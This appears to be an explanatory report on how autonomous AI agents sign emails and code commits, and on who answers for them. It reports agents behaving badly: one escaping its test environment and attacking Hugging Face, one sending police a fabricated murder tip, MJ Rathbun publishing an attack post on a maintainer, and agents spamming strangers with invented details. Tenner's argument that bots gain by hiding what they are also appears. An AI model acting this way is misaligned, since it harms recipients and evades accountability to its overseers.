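# Whose name belongs on messages sent by autonomous AI agents

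## The names an agent's message can carry

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Agents now email people who have never dealt with them or with whoever runs them. These messages can carry the name of the company that made the model, the name of the person or organisation running the agent, or a name of the agent's own. There is no general convention. The choice can affect how much recipients trust the message, who is legally responsible for it and where complaints go.

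### One message, four signatures

An invented example makes the choice concrete. Eastmere Tool Library, a small charity, lends hand tools to people who cannot afford to buy them. It needs more tools, so a member of staff opens an account with Quillhost, a company that hosts agents and gives each one a mailbox, and types in a task: find people nearby who may have tools to spare, and write to them. The agent runs on Osier, a model made by Osier Labs. It finds Ruth Hale, a retired joiner, on the web page of a woodworkers' guild and emails her to ask whether she would give her old planes and chisels to a lending library. Nobody at the charity reads the email before it goes. The text does not name the library, so Hale has to go by the signature, which could take any of these forms:

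- Osier, an AI model from Osier Labs
- Eastmere Tool Library
- Nora Bell
- Nora, an AI agent run by Eastmere Tool Library

Real agents have introduced themselves in similar ways. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reprinted an email from "an autonomous Claude instance", Claude being Anthropic's model. The agent had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and was not allowed to use its operator's identity. The email's opening lines give the model's name but not the name of whoever set the task. The thank-you email that the programmer Rob Pike received in December 2025 also carried a model's name. Other agents have personal names. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent* describes an email about a networking event from "Gaskell", an agent running on Anthropic's models and part of a team of seven agents with three human overseers.

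Messages can also identify both the agent and its operator, though sometimes only after the recipient has replied. In *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, Danjou recounts a business pitch from "Elif", who seemed to have read Danjou's posts on code review. Danjou replied and asked how many customers the product had. Danjou learned from the response that it had none, and that Elif was an AI agent whose operator, Lee, was an AI researcher in Arizona.

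### Who sees what, and who can stop it

The charity in the example is the operator, the person or organisation that gives an agent its task and deploys it. (The EU's AI Act uses "operator" more broadly.) Osier Labs is the vendor, the company that makes or hosts the model. Quillhost is a platform, a company between the vendor and the operator that hosts agents and may supply their mailboxes. Hale is the recipient and, like most recipients of such mail, has no prior relationship with the agent.

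These parties see different things. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe an operator who controls the agent's objectives, its standing instructions, its tools and the software loop that keeps calling the model. The vendor receives the text that goes into each call, returns the text that comes out and ties both to an account. Chocron and colleagues assume the vendor logs these calls for a limited time. The vendor does not see the agent's tools or actions in the outside world. In this arrangement, Osier Labs would have a draft of the email to Hale without knowing whether the agent ever sent it. Hale would have the email but could not see the account.

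The same gap has mattered outside email. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could see the attack, and OpenAI knew that something had gone wrong in an evaluation. According to Chocron and colleagues, the attack was traced to the agent only when the two investigations were connected.

Chocron and colleagues assume that the operator runs the agent on infrastructure it controls, but Eastmere Tool Library's agent runs on Quillhost's platform. Quillhost may therefore hold the record of which emails went out. If it also buys model calls under its own account, the vendor's log identifies Quillhost, and only Quillhost can tell which customer set the task. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, studied the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and describe a similar division of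 control on platforms where businesses build their own agents. The platform cannot anticipate every use, the customer cannot inspect the model's behaviour, and neither fully controls what the other contributes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the result "accountability fragmentation", because some risks arise only when parts from different firms interact. It still proposes that the organisation using the AI be primarily responsible.

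More than one of these parties can halt an agent. The charity can withdraw the task, and Quillhost can shut the agent down. A vendor that has identified the right account could warn its holder, or slow, suspend or close the account. But Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop only 20 of the 30 agents, and no documented stop option for four that act autonomously. On some business platforms, the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

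Cutting off an agent's email is a narrower remedy, since the agent can carry on with whatever else it was doing. AgentMail supplies mailboxes to agents, and its *Create Inbox* documentation page describes a setting that deactivates an inbox at a chosen time. Gaskell told the Semafor reporter that another agent on its team had lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval.

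A vendor can log or prevent an agent's messages only while the model runs on the vendor's own machines. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that others can use and modify such a model without the developer's oversight or control. If Osier were open-weight and Quillhost ran its own copy, Osier Labs' name might still appear at the bottom of the email to Hale, but Osier Labs would have no log of that email and no way to prevent the next one.

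"Nora" refers to something narrower than "Osier". *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent instance as the model, together with basic functions such as memory, set up for a particular user. Each instance has its own history of interactions and its own tools, and the paper compares it to a running program, which has its own process number even when other copies are open. Osier may be running as thousands of instances for unrelated operators, so a complaint about "Osier" does not identify the instance that wrote to Hale, though a complaint about "Nora" might. But Chan and colleagues also point out that agents are not legal entities. Unless the name leads to an account, Hale has nobody to hold responsible and nobody to write to except Nora.

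### Where a name can sit

An email has at least six places for a name. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), the standard for email layout, defines the parts of the address and leaves the rest largely to the sender.

- The display name is optional free text that mail programs show beside or instead of the sending address.
- The part of the address before the @ sign identifies one mailbox.
- The domain after the @ sign may belong to the operator, the platform or the vendor.
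- The signature sits at the foot of the text. The agent may write it, or the platform may add it to every message.
- A notice in the body might read "An AI system wrote this message."
- A hidden header is an extra line of data that travels with the email and that mail programs do not normally display. The standard permits such lines and attaches no meaning to them.

The names in these places can differ. AgentMail treats the mailbox name, domain, display name and signature as separate, optional settings. When a customer leaves the address settings blank, the platform generates a random mailbox name at its own domain. With similar defaults at Quillhost, Hale could get an email from a string of random characters at Quillhost's domain, with "Nora Bell" as the display name and "Eastmere Tool Library" at the foot. The domain would correctly show who supplies the mailbox, and the signature who wants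 the tools, but a careful reader could take the mismatch for a sign of fraud even if nobody meant to mislead Hale.

Fraudsters exploit the same freedom by showing a well-known name above an unrelated address. The IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, calls this an increasingly common attack and places it outside the scope of DMARC, its standard for checking the domain a message claims to come from. Mail authentication can therefore help confirm the domain without establishing that the display name or the signature is true.

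### What a recipient may want to know

Hale may want to know whether a machine wrote to her, who stands behind the message, and who can make it stop. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, ask what accountability requires and reach a similar list. They suggest that people affected by someone else's agent may need to know what the agent did, what authority it claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. An operator can have a complete technical record without the affected person having any of this information.

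Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents. They found monitoring records clearly visible in 37 and a way to contest an agent's action clearly visible in one. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and firms may have unpublished controls, so the counts measure what an outsider such as Hale can find out.

Each signature on the invented email would leave her with different information:

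| Signature | Is this a machine? | Who stands behind it? | Who can make it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osier, an AI model from Osier Labs | Yes | The model's maker appears, but not the charity | Osier Labs, if it hosts the model and can find the account |
| Eastmere Tool Library | No indication | The charity | The charity |
| Nora Bell | No indication, and the name suggests a person | No indication | No indication |
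| Nora, an AI agent run by Eastmere Tool Library | Yes | The charity | The charity |

The combined signature does best here, but it only makes claims, and a swindler could type the same words. It also gives Hale no address that a person reads. If she replies asking for no more email, her reply goes to the agent's mailbox, and whether the emails stop depends on how the charity set up the agent.

A notice that only discloses that an AI system wrote the message is less useful. It does address a real problem, since *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) observes that the recipient of an agent's email may not know that an AI system is involved. Hale might read the compliments about her joinery differently once she knew, but the notice wouldn't help her find the charity. If the message carries only the charity's name, she knows whom to ring, but she may well assume that a volunteer picked her out and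 wrote to her personally.

The party behind a message can often stop it, but not always. The operator may have stopped paying attention, or may want the harm. Someone else may have redirected the agent with instructions hidden in a web page it read. Hale would then need the platform or the vendor to step in, and an ill-intentioned operator has good reason to leave both names out.

An agent can also be stoppable without its operator's name being public. Chan and colleagues argue that linking an agent to a legal identity need not make that identity public, and they compare the link to a car's licence plate and the registry behind it. Their concern is privacy, since less anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. This concern is stronger for a private individual like Elif's operator than for a registered charity. Hale could use a reference number like this to get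 the agent stopped without learning who ran it, provided that someone kept the registry and acted on her report.

### What the evidence can settle

Reported incidents show what happened to particular recipients and what angered or reassured them. They cannot show how often agents' messages cause trouble, because an incident becomes known only if somebody chooses to write about it. Product documentation and community rules show which name appears by default. Finding out whether the name itself changes a reader's trust takes an experiment that keeps the message the same and varies the named sender.

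Legal texts establish what a sender must disclose and who may be liable, but not whether senders comply. Email standards specify exactly what a mail system can verify, but they don't cover what a reader will notice. Proposals for identifying individual agents describe what a name could do if enough parties recognised it. In tracing tests, researchers try to trace an agent's behaviour back to an account. These tests bear most directly on whether a complaint can reach someone with the power to act, but their results hold only where the vendor keeps logs and agrees to search them.

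## What happened when agents wrote to strangers

Of the agent messages that recipients and journalists have published, many carried the agent's own name, some carried a model's name, and a few carried a person's. The published reactions are mostly hostile, but recipients blamed different parties, and some operators were much easier to find than others.

### A model's name

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language, received an email praising his four decades of work in computing. The display name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model" and the address was claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org. The signature gave the model's name, "AI Village" and the project's web address. Below it was a notice that the recipient was dealing with an AI system and that its conversations are posted online by default. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025)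 reproduces the whole message.

The email named the model and the project and made clear that a machine was writing. It did not name Sage, the US non-profit that runs AI Village, or any person who worked there. Pike responded publicly on Bluesky, in a post addressed to "you people", who were "spending trillions" on equipment while having "your vile machines" thank him for striving for simpler software. He named no company, but trillions is a sum for the whole AI industry, not one non-profit. Nothing in the post suggests that he cared which organisation had sent the email.

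Willison traced the email to AI Village through its signature. At AI Village, agents running on several vendors' models pursue goals that the organisers set, and the public can replay what the agents do. The email was harder to find in the replay, so Willison downloaded the data behind the page and had a coding agent reconstruct the sequence of events. The day's goal was to "do random acts of kindness", and the Claude agent had picked Pike as its third recipient, after two other well-known designers of programming languages. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had emailed thanks to The Carpentries, an educational non-profit, under the display name "GPT-5.2 Model". AI Village's emails therefore carried two vendors' product names, although neither vendor had sent them.

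Willison called this "a bad design choice". He mentions only "a few comments" from people outraged that Anthropic would email strangers this way, when Anthropic had no part in the experiment, so the mistake may have been uncommon. But it was easy to make, because the display name at the top of the email includes a famous product, and most readers wouldn't recognize the project's name at the bottom. In a report for Gizmodo, *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, Hawking described the sender as a "user" called "Claude Opus 4.5 Model" and credited Willison with finding out where the email came from, although the project's web address was in the signature.

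Blaming Anthropic is sometimes correct. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police fabricated information about an unsolved killing during one of Anthropic's internal tests, so the vendor was also the operator. A recipient who saw only the name "Claude" on a message could not tell whether it came from Anthropic's own test or from an unrelated non-profit's experiment.

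AI Village agents had emailed strangers before the message to Pike. Shoshannah Tekofsky described an earlier run in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a November 2025 post on AI Digest's *Village blog*. According to the passage Willison quotes, agents running on four Claude models sent about 300 emails to NGOs and game journalists within two weeks. Most contained factual errors or invented information. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails probably reached nobody.

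Willison thought this focus on errors missed the real fault, which was letting agents write to strangers without human review. The remark about crediting the emails to a model came in brackets. Willison also doubted that a thank-you note from an AI system could feel meaningful, an objection that would apply whatever name was at the bottom. Pike's anger is therefore poor evidence about whose name the email should have carried. If Sage had signed the email in its own name, fewer readers would probably have blamed Anthropic, but Pike might have been just as furious.

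Adam Binksmith, co-creator of AI Village, answered Willison on Twitter. The team had told the agents, both in their standing instructions and in direct messages, to stop sending unsolicited email. Binksmith conceded that this should probably have happened earlier, when agents began emailing organisations as part of a goal to reduce poverty, but still thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time. In this case, a famous recipient and a widely read blog brought the complaint to someone who could act on it. In the passages Willison reprinted, Binksmith addressed whether the agents should write to strangers but not the criticism of the agents' names.

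### An agent's own name

Many agents sign with a name of their own instead of the model's. In February 2026 one called Aris emailed Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher, about his argument that people may never be able to tell whether an AI is conscious. Drawing on a Financial Times profile, Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious* that a Stanford student had left Aris to pursue its own research. Shevlin wrote back, but the exchange ended almost at once because Aris had used up its token budget, its allowance for calls to a model. In September 2026 Tom's Guide reported multiple cases of agents writing directly to the researchers who study them, in *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own*.

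Shevlin's reply helps balance Pike's. Faisal tells the story as background to Shevlin's later job at Google DeepMind, and it might have received much less attention without that job. An email that mildly interests its recipient rarely makes news, so the published cases overrepresent those that angered somebody.

#### MJ Rathbun

The best-known message sent under an agent's own name was a public attack on a named person. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun used the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, to propose a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code. The agent responded with a 1,100-word blog post about him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About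 AI Generated Article* quotes the post, which accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of deciding "that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

"MJ Rathbun" could pass for a person's name. A reader of Shambaugh's blog matched the agent's profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. Crustaceans are a running joke among users of OpenClaw, the software the agent ran on, and Willison (2026) noticed a suspicious row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on its GitHub profile. People familiar with OpenClaw could recognise this kind of account, and the agent had identified itself as an OpenClaw agent. Other readers would have needed to look beyond the name to learn that it was not a person.

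Shambaugh wrote that he had already identified the author as an agent when the post appeared, so he understood that the rant did not come from an obsessive human who might wish him physical harm. This is the clearest published case of a recipient benefiting from knowing that the sender is a machine.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) described the agent as "of unknown ownership". He asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs, and said the owner could contact him anonymously. He and a reader also charted the account's activity and found that it ran for 59 hours without a break, with the hit piece published about eight hours in. The chart was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it didn't show whose software it was. Shambaugh had nothing like the two matching investigations that explained the Hugging Face intrusion.

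Asking the agent did not identify its operator either. In a GitHub comment, it said it "was deployed by MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which meant itself. It also disputed that "the operator is responsible", arguing that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a line to its instructions. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against reading much into it. The operator's later conduct also undercuts the argument, since the agent's GitHub account went quiet soon after Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down.

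The operator came forward six days after the attack but stayed anonymous. They called the agent a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. They had supervised it with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and had switched between models from several vendors so that no one company had a full record of its activity. If the attack had carried a vendor's name, it would have led Shambaugh to a company with, at best, part of that record. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself to avoid starting a witch hunt.

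It remains uncertain how far the agent acted alone. The Decoder reports that the operator claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication. Shambaugh put the odds of that at 75%. He gave 20% to an operator who ordered or approved the attack and 5% to a human pretending to be an AI. He cited the speed and volume of the work, and the clear difference in style between the agent's posts and the operator's, as evidence of autonomy. But the operator was anonymous, and nobody could verify their account. 404 Media wrote of an "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that a great deal of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, came from humans posing as AI.

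A reader's comment under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) argued that without the prompt nobody can know that the agent was autonomous, and that the human should bear the blame in any case, since an AI can no more assume responsibility than a typewriter can. Shambaugh also thought that the exact degree of autonomy made little difference to the target, but it does affect what the name conveys. Shambaugh could not tell by looking at "MJ Rathbun" whether it was a pseudonym for an operator who had ordered the attack or the name of a program whose owner wasn't watching.

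Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his own account or the full GitHub discussion. He thought this happened because the agent's post was well crafted and emotionally compelling, and because checking every claim took effort. The agent's name may also have contributed by making the dispute look like one between two programmers, but his estimate is only an impression and can't be used to separate the effect of the name from that of the writing.

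The news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh observed that the more than 1,300 people who commented on the site's statement knew whom to be unhappy with. Their pressure could work because Ars Technica has a reputation to lose. An agent's name puts little reputation at stake if the operator can drop it and start again under another.

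#### The iLands agents

iLands is a platform on which users create agents that have names, memories and email addresses. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, explained the idea in a statement that Smith (2026) reposted. Agents spend tokens whenever they think or write, at roughly 1,000 tokens to the dollar, and earn more by selling their work. When the balance reaches zero they go into a recoverable state called "Deep Rest". Tang gave the population as more than 27,000.

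In August and September 2026, many of these agents looked for customers by email, and several recipients published the messages. Kgomo collected examples in *When the Senders Are Machines*, and Ernie Smith described a flood of these emails in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026). Other accounts came from the games site Rascal (Codega, *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module*, 2026), Futurism (Tangermann, *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, 2026) and a philosophy blog (Weinberg, *A Request from an AI*, 2026).

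| Name | Recipient | Purpose | How it identified itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razzlo | The founder of DB Pro, a software product | To sell a $20 research brief | As an AI from iLands |
| Christopher | Jonas Kgomo | To sell a memo on marketing a publishing tool | "Sent by an AI agent on iLands", below the signature |
| Leo Ashford | Ernie Smith | To sell research | "I'm an AI agent", from an address at iLands.app |
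| Valdris | Rascal | To advertise a game adventure | As an iLands agent |
| Yun | Futurism | To earn a first $20 | As an AI agent from iLands |
| Clips | Justin Weinberg | To get help entering an essay contest | "an autonomous AI agent on iLands" |

All six agents said they were machines and named the platform. None of the published accounts gives the legal name of the user who created the agent. Rascal's account came closest. In it, Codega traced Valdris to a user called "Maltrix", who had probably set the task, but found only the username.

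Recipients mostly blamed the platform. Smith, a freelance writer, was insulted that bots were seeking the same work and called them "some random company's business model". The shared domain led to iLands, and a search on X led to Tang. Smith asked for comment, got none, and concluded that Tang did not care about the disruption. In the post with Tang's statement, Smith also accused iLands of disregarding CAN-SPAM, the US law on commercial email. Tangermann also named iLands and Tang but could not independently verify Tang's identity.

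The shared name also let recipients see the scale of the problem. Each agent wrote under a different first name, so any one message could look like an isolated odd email. In *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, Koebler (2026) searched a newsroom's inbox for "iLands" and found the messages together. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, counted about 40 in a week. Nearly all opened with a reference to his research, and most asked for money or paid work.

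When Sebo complained in public, Tang apologised and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. iLands promised to look at limits on sending and added an unsubscribe option. Koebler confirmed that the emails now had a link for refusing one email or all mail from iLands. The link works without anyone having to identify Maltrix or the other users. iLands could offer it because it controlled all the agents' mailboxes and had put its own name on their messages.

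Tang's denial does not settle who was responsible. Even if neither the company nor any user told the agents to write to Sebo, they wrote because they needed tokens, and iLands had built the system that required them to earn tokens. Tang answered that iLands had not invented the scarcity, since running an agent costs money and the company was already covering much of the bill. Either way, the question is about the platform's design, and a complaint to one user would hardly have addressed it.

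Recipients sometimes missed the agents' disclosure that they were AI. Valdris's email to Rascal said an AI agent had written it, but the staff member who replied five days later with the site's policy against AI-generated work did not realise that no person had written the pitch. Codega does not explain why. A busy reader may well notice the name and the request and skip the rest.

The label did not give careful readers all the information they wanted. Christopher's email to Kgomo was identified as AI-written in its text and again below the signature. Kgomo still did not know whether a person was using software to make contact or the software had decided to do so, and asked who would take responsibility for the exchange if Kgomo answered. Kgomo proposes that an agent should also disclose whose authority it is using, what that authority permits and how to reach someone who can stop it. A legal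 duty to name the person represented would provide some of this information.

The names annoyed some recipients. Tangermann read the human names as an apparent attempt to win sympathy. Yun's profile picture seemed to show a child, and its email called looking for work "a survival mechanic". Yun's name, picture and plea for money all appealed for sympathy, so it is unclear how much of the irritation the name caused. Kgomo notes that the examples do not establish how many people heard from agents or how many welcomed it, so these reactions may not be typical. The people who published the examples were mainly journalists, writers and academics, whose addresses are easy to find and who can complain publicly.

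Clips had written an essay for a philosophy competition organised by Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell. The rules allow autonomous agents to enter, but each entry needs a human custodian who supplies a real name and email address. The custodian handles correspondence and does not count as the author. Clips was having trouble with this condition, so it wrote to Weinberg. A signature usually identifies both who wrote a work and who answers for it, but under these rules an agent's name could identify only the author.

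#### Tenner and the case for hiding

The Claude agent that wrote to Bruce Schneier signed off as "Tenner (the agent)". Its email named the model and the agent but not the operator. One of the agent's rules was never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. Schneier called this message and one from a second agent "vaguely coherent", joked about what AI training data must suggest about him, and blamed nobody in particular.

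The AI that wrote Tenner's email identified itself as an AI in the first line of everything it posted. It reported that websites' automated defences still blocked it, just as they would a bot that hadn't disclosed this. "There is no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled," it wrote, and it argued that bots therefore had every incentive to conceal what they were.

This is an agent's report on about twenty hours of its own activity, and it supports a narrower conclusion. Many of the refusals Tenner listed had to do with its network address or the age of its account. A filter that rejects a connection on those grounds ignores the declaration, so neither declaring nor hiding helps.

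Hiding that a message comes from an AI becomes an advantage when a human reads the disclosure and acts on it. Valdris, an iLands agent, found that the games site EN World does not accept AI-generated work, and did not email it. Yun, another iLands agent, told Futurism that it had passed over an outlet with a similar policy. Rascal turned Valdris down under its own policy. An agent willing to pose as a person could have approached all of these outlets and might have been considered. A publisher may reasonably refuse AI-generated work, but these policies put agents that identify themselves at a disadvantage, which a dishonest operator can avoid by choosing a human name and leaving out the AI label.

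### A person's name

In July 2026 the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré received an email from "June Barton", at june@vectorguidehq.com, offering to introduce her to the founder of a wellness app called RiseGuide. It read like any other publicist's pitch, and when Harrison Dupré didn't answer, a second email followed. Barton did not exist, and *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Barton's profile picture still had the watermark of a website that generates faces.

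The email address identified the sender, because its domain redirected to the website of Movchan Agency, a UK-based public relations firm. Barton was one of several invented publicists. Harrison Dupré held the agency responsible and contacted its clients. RiseGuide's founder, Oleksandr Matsiuk, confirmed that the agency worked for the company but said the company had not known of the practice. The false name misled journalists about who was writing to them and left a client unaware of who was speaking for it. If the agency had used an ordinary webmail address, the search might have ended with the watermark.

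The invented publicists may not have been the work of an autonomous agent, since a member of staff can write under a false name and add a generated photograph. The case is relevant because Harrison Dupré objected to being led to believe the publicists were real people. Disclosure would have addressed that complaint, but it did not address Pike's, because he knew he was hearing from a machine and resented it.

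A message sent under a real person's name can also mislead. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, describes a growing number of emails that appear to come from a single kind of prompt: find 500 writers and bloggers, then send each a customised message from the user's own account. The emails carry the operator's name, so recipients can tell who is responsible. Sloan still considers the practice "fundamentally dishonest", because the messages go out of their way to connect the sender's project to the recipient's work, sometimes to obscure parts of it. A reader takes that as a sign that the sender has spent time on them, when nobody has. Sloan inferred the use of AI from the emails' form, so some senders may have put in more effort than this description allows.

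The opposite difficulty arises when the person named on a message denies having meant to send it. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reported a user's claim that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from the user's Gmail account without permission. The headline quotes a reaction that "AI went too far", so at least some of the blame fell on the software. But the evidence is the user's word, and the user might have approved the email and forgotten, given a broader instruction than intended, or invented the story.

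To the FBI, an email from that account would have appeared to come from its owner. The address would have led the FBI straight to a real person, which a name could not do for Shambaugh or the recipients of iLands mail. It would not have shown whether that person had written the email, approved it or known about it. A line stating that ChatGPT had sent the message from the user's account would at least have prompted the FBI to ask, though it could have found out only from the records of the user's instructions.

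## How products and communities sign agents' work by default

If an operator doesn't choose a signature, the product supplies one. The fact that a company chose a default isn't evidence that the default serves recipients. Communities that receive agents' work have written their own rules, some of which conflict with the products' defaults. Several of the defaults and rules below changed during 2026.

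The public record is fullest for code. Most programmers keep their work in Git, a program that stores each set of changes as a "commit" with an author's name, an email address and a message. The message can end with "trailers", lines with a label and a value. The "Co-authored-by" trailer came from GitHub, where pairs of programmers used it to share credit, according to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026), a guide to OpenAI's coding agent. Coding agents now use it too.

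### What coding agents put in the record

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ends its commit messages with two lines by default. According to *Attribution & Output*, an unofficial copy of the product's documentation, the first line is "Generated with Claude Code" and the second credits "Claude Sonnet 4.6" as co-author, with the address noreply@anthropic.com. Readers learn which model did the work, but since that is a no-reply address, anyone with a question has to ask the developer who made the commit.

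Developers can reword or remove these lines. Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* also describes "managed" settings, which a company's IT department installs and its staff cannot override. An employer could use them to keep the co-author line on or off everyone's commits.

In March 2026, OpenAI's Codex committed under the developer's own name and email address by default, and *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* (2026) explained how to make it commit as "Codex" instead. OpenAI had added a co-author line in February. According to the guide, this line appears unless the developer turns it off, but according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, it appears only if the developer has enabled a separate feature. OpenAI's file is the better authority, so a Codex commit may well look like the work of a person alone.

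The co-author line may be missing even when the feature is on. OpenAI's developers first tried a script that would edit the commit message automatically, then settled on an instruction in the model's prompt. According to the guide, the model usually follows this instruction, but not always. Nothing checks the name either, so a developer could credit someone who had never seen the code. The sample file's example of a custom value is "Jane Doe".

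Cursor is a code editor with built-in agents. In the company forum thread *Fix auto commit ammend of cursor to match Linux kernel recommendations*, a staff member explained that agents in the editor and on the command line added "Made-with: Cursor" to commits, while agents on Cursor's servers added "Co-authored-by: Cursor". Users could switch off the first line but not the second, and staff said in an April thread, *Autonomous Commit Attribution* (2026), that this was intended. By the summer, according to *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, the agents on Cursor's servers were committing as "Cursor Agent" and listing the user as co-author.

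Some users resented having Cursor added to their commits as a co-author. In *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?*, one asked why Cursor had changed the default and faced amending a series of commits by hand. The same user noticed that Cursor's agent seemed to be collecting GitHub badges for its co-authorship. Another, in *Allow disabling "Made-with*, wanted the older "Made-with" line removed as well, partly because some teams forbid any mention of AI tools. These users are operators who wanted less disclosure, but the people who receive the code might want more.

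GitHub's own agent, Copilot, gives readers the most information. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes how each commit names Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as the co-author, and links to a log of the agent's session. In April, GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced a cryptographic signature too. GitHub marks the signed commits "Verified", which means that they came from the agent and nobody has tampered with them, but not that anyone has checked the code.

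GitHub can name both parties reliably because it runs the agent and knows which account assigned the task. An agent on a developer's own computer normally uses the developer's Git settings, so it signs with the developer's name unless something overrides them. Cursor's local and server-side agents differ in the same way. Whose name comes first may depend more on where the agent runs than on any view of who the author is.

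### Tool or co-author

A "Made-with" label implies that the agent is a tool, like a text editor, and that the developer answers for the output. "Co-authored-by" describes a second contributor, which may be more accurate if the agent chose the approach, wrote the code and tested it while the developer skimmed the result.

The co-author line was meant for people, who can explain a decision, fix a mistake or lose their reputation. Someone with a complaint can't get any of this from a model credited at a no-reply address, so the line may make responsibility look shared when all of it still falls on the developer. A "made with" line keeps attention on the responsible person but gives little indication of how much that person decided. Claude Code uses both "Generated with" and "Co-Authored-By" by default, so the wording is a poor guide to where a company thinks responsibility lies.

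### The Linux kernel's two lines

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, found a way to name AI software without presenting it as responsible. They send proposed changes, called patches, largely through public mailing lists, so a patch is often an email to strangers. At a 2025 meeting, the kernel's maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the written policy shipped with Linux 7.0.

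Every kernel patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line because only humans can legally make the certification. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The original policy had a separate "Assisted-by" line for the agent's name and model version. If the agent was Claude, for example, a reader could see that it had helped without mistaking Claude or Anthropic for the party to contact.

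The "Assisted-by" line did not last the year. In July Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, objected that the project's history was turning into free advertising for AI companies. Corbet (2026), who handled the documentation patches, replied on the mailing list that recording the model would help developers find every commit made with it if a court ruled against it over copyright or it proved prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet could not say whether either use would ever matter, and noted that only 706 commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5%, carried the line.

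Three weeks later, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, put forward Brauner's proposal to replace the names with "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding what the model had been used for, such as design, code or tests. This may be more useful to a reviewer than the model's brand. At least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before accepting patches.

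Greg Kroah-Hartman, another maintainer, opposed dropping the requirement altogether and wrote in a July exchange on the list that the "Assisted-by" line was "useful already for many patches". By October he supported dropping it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes a proposal to abolish the line by Sasha Levin, who had originally pushed for a written policy. About 10% of 18,533 commits to Linux 7.3 carried the line, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors did not know the rule and others deliberately ignored it, so maintainers could not tell from a missing line whether a contributor had used AI.

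Laurent Pinchart answered that clear expectations are worth stating even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, dismissed "stupid rules" against using particular tools. That is an argument against banning AI, but it doesn't settle whether contributors should disclose that they used it.

By early November the kernel's page on AI assistants no longer had a section on the line. An October report by the Linux news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), says maintainers still wanted the information but preferred it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers read the cover letter, but it does not become part of the commit. LPAR complains that anyone who later finds a defect will struggle to learn whether an AI wrote the faulty code. The change undermines the "batch number" purpose, though so many contributors had left the line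 blank that it could not have helped trace much of the affected code.

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks contributors to explain which tools they used, which parts of the work those tools affected and how they tested it. If the code came from a few short prompts, they should include the prompts. Maintainers may treat the patch like any other, ask for more testing or reject it outright.

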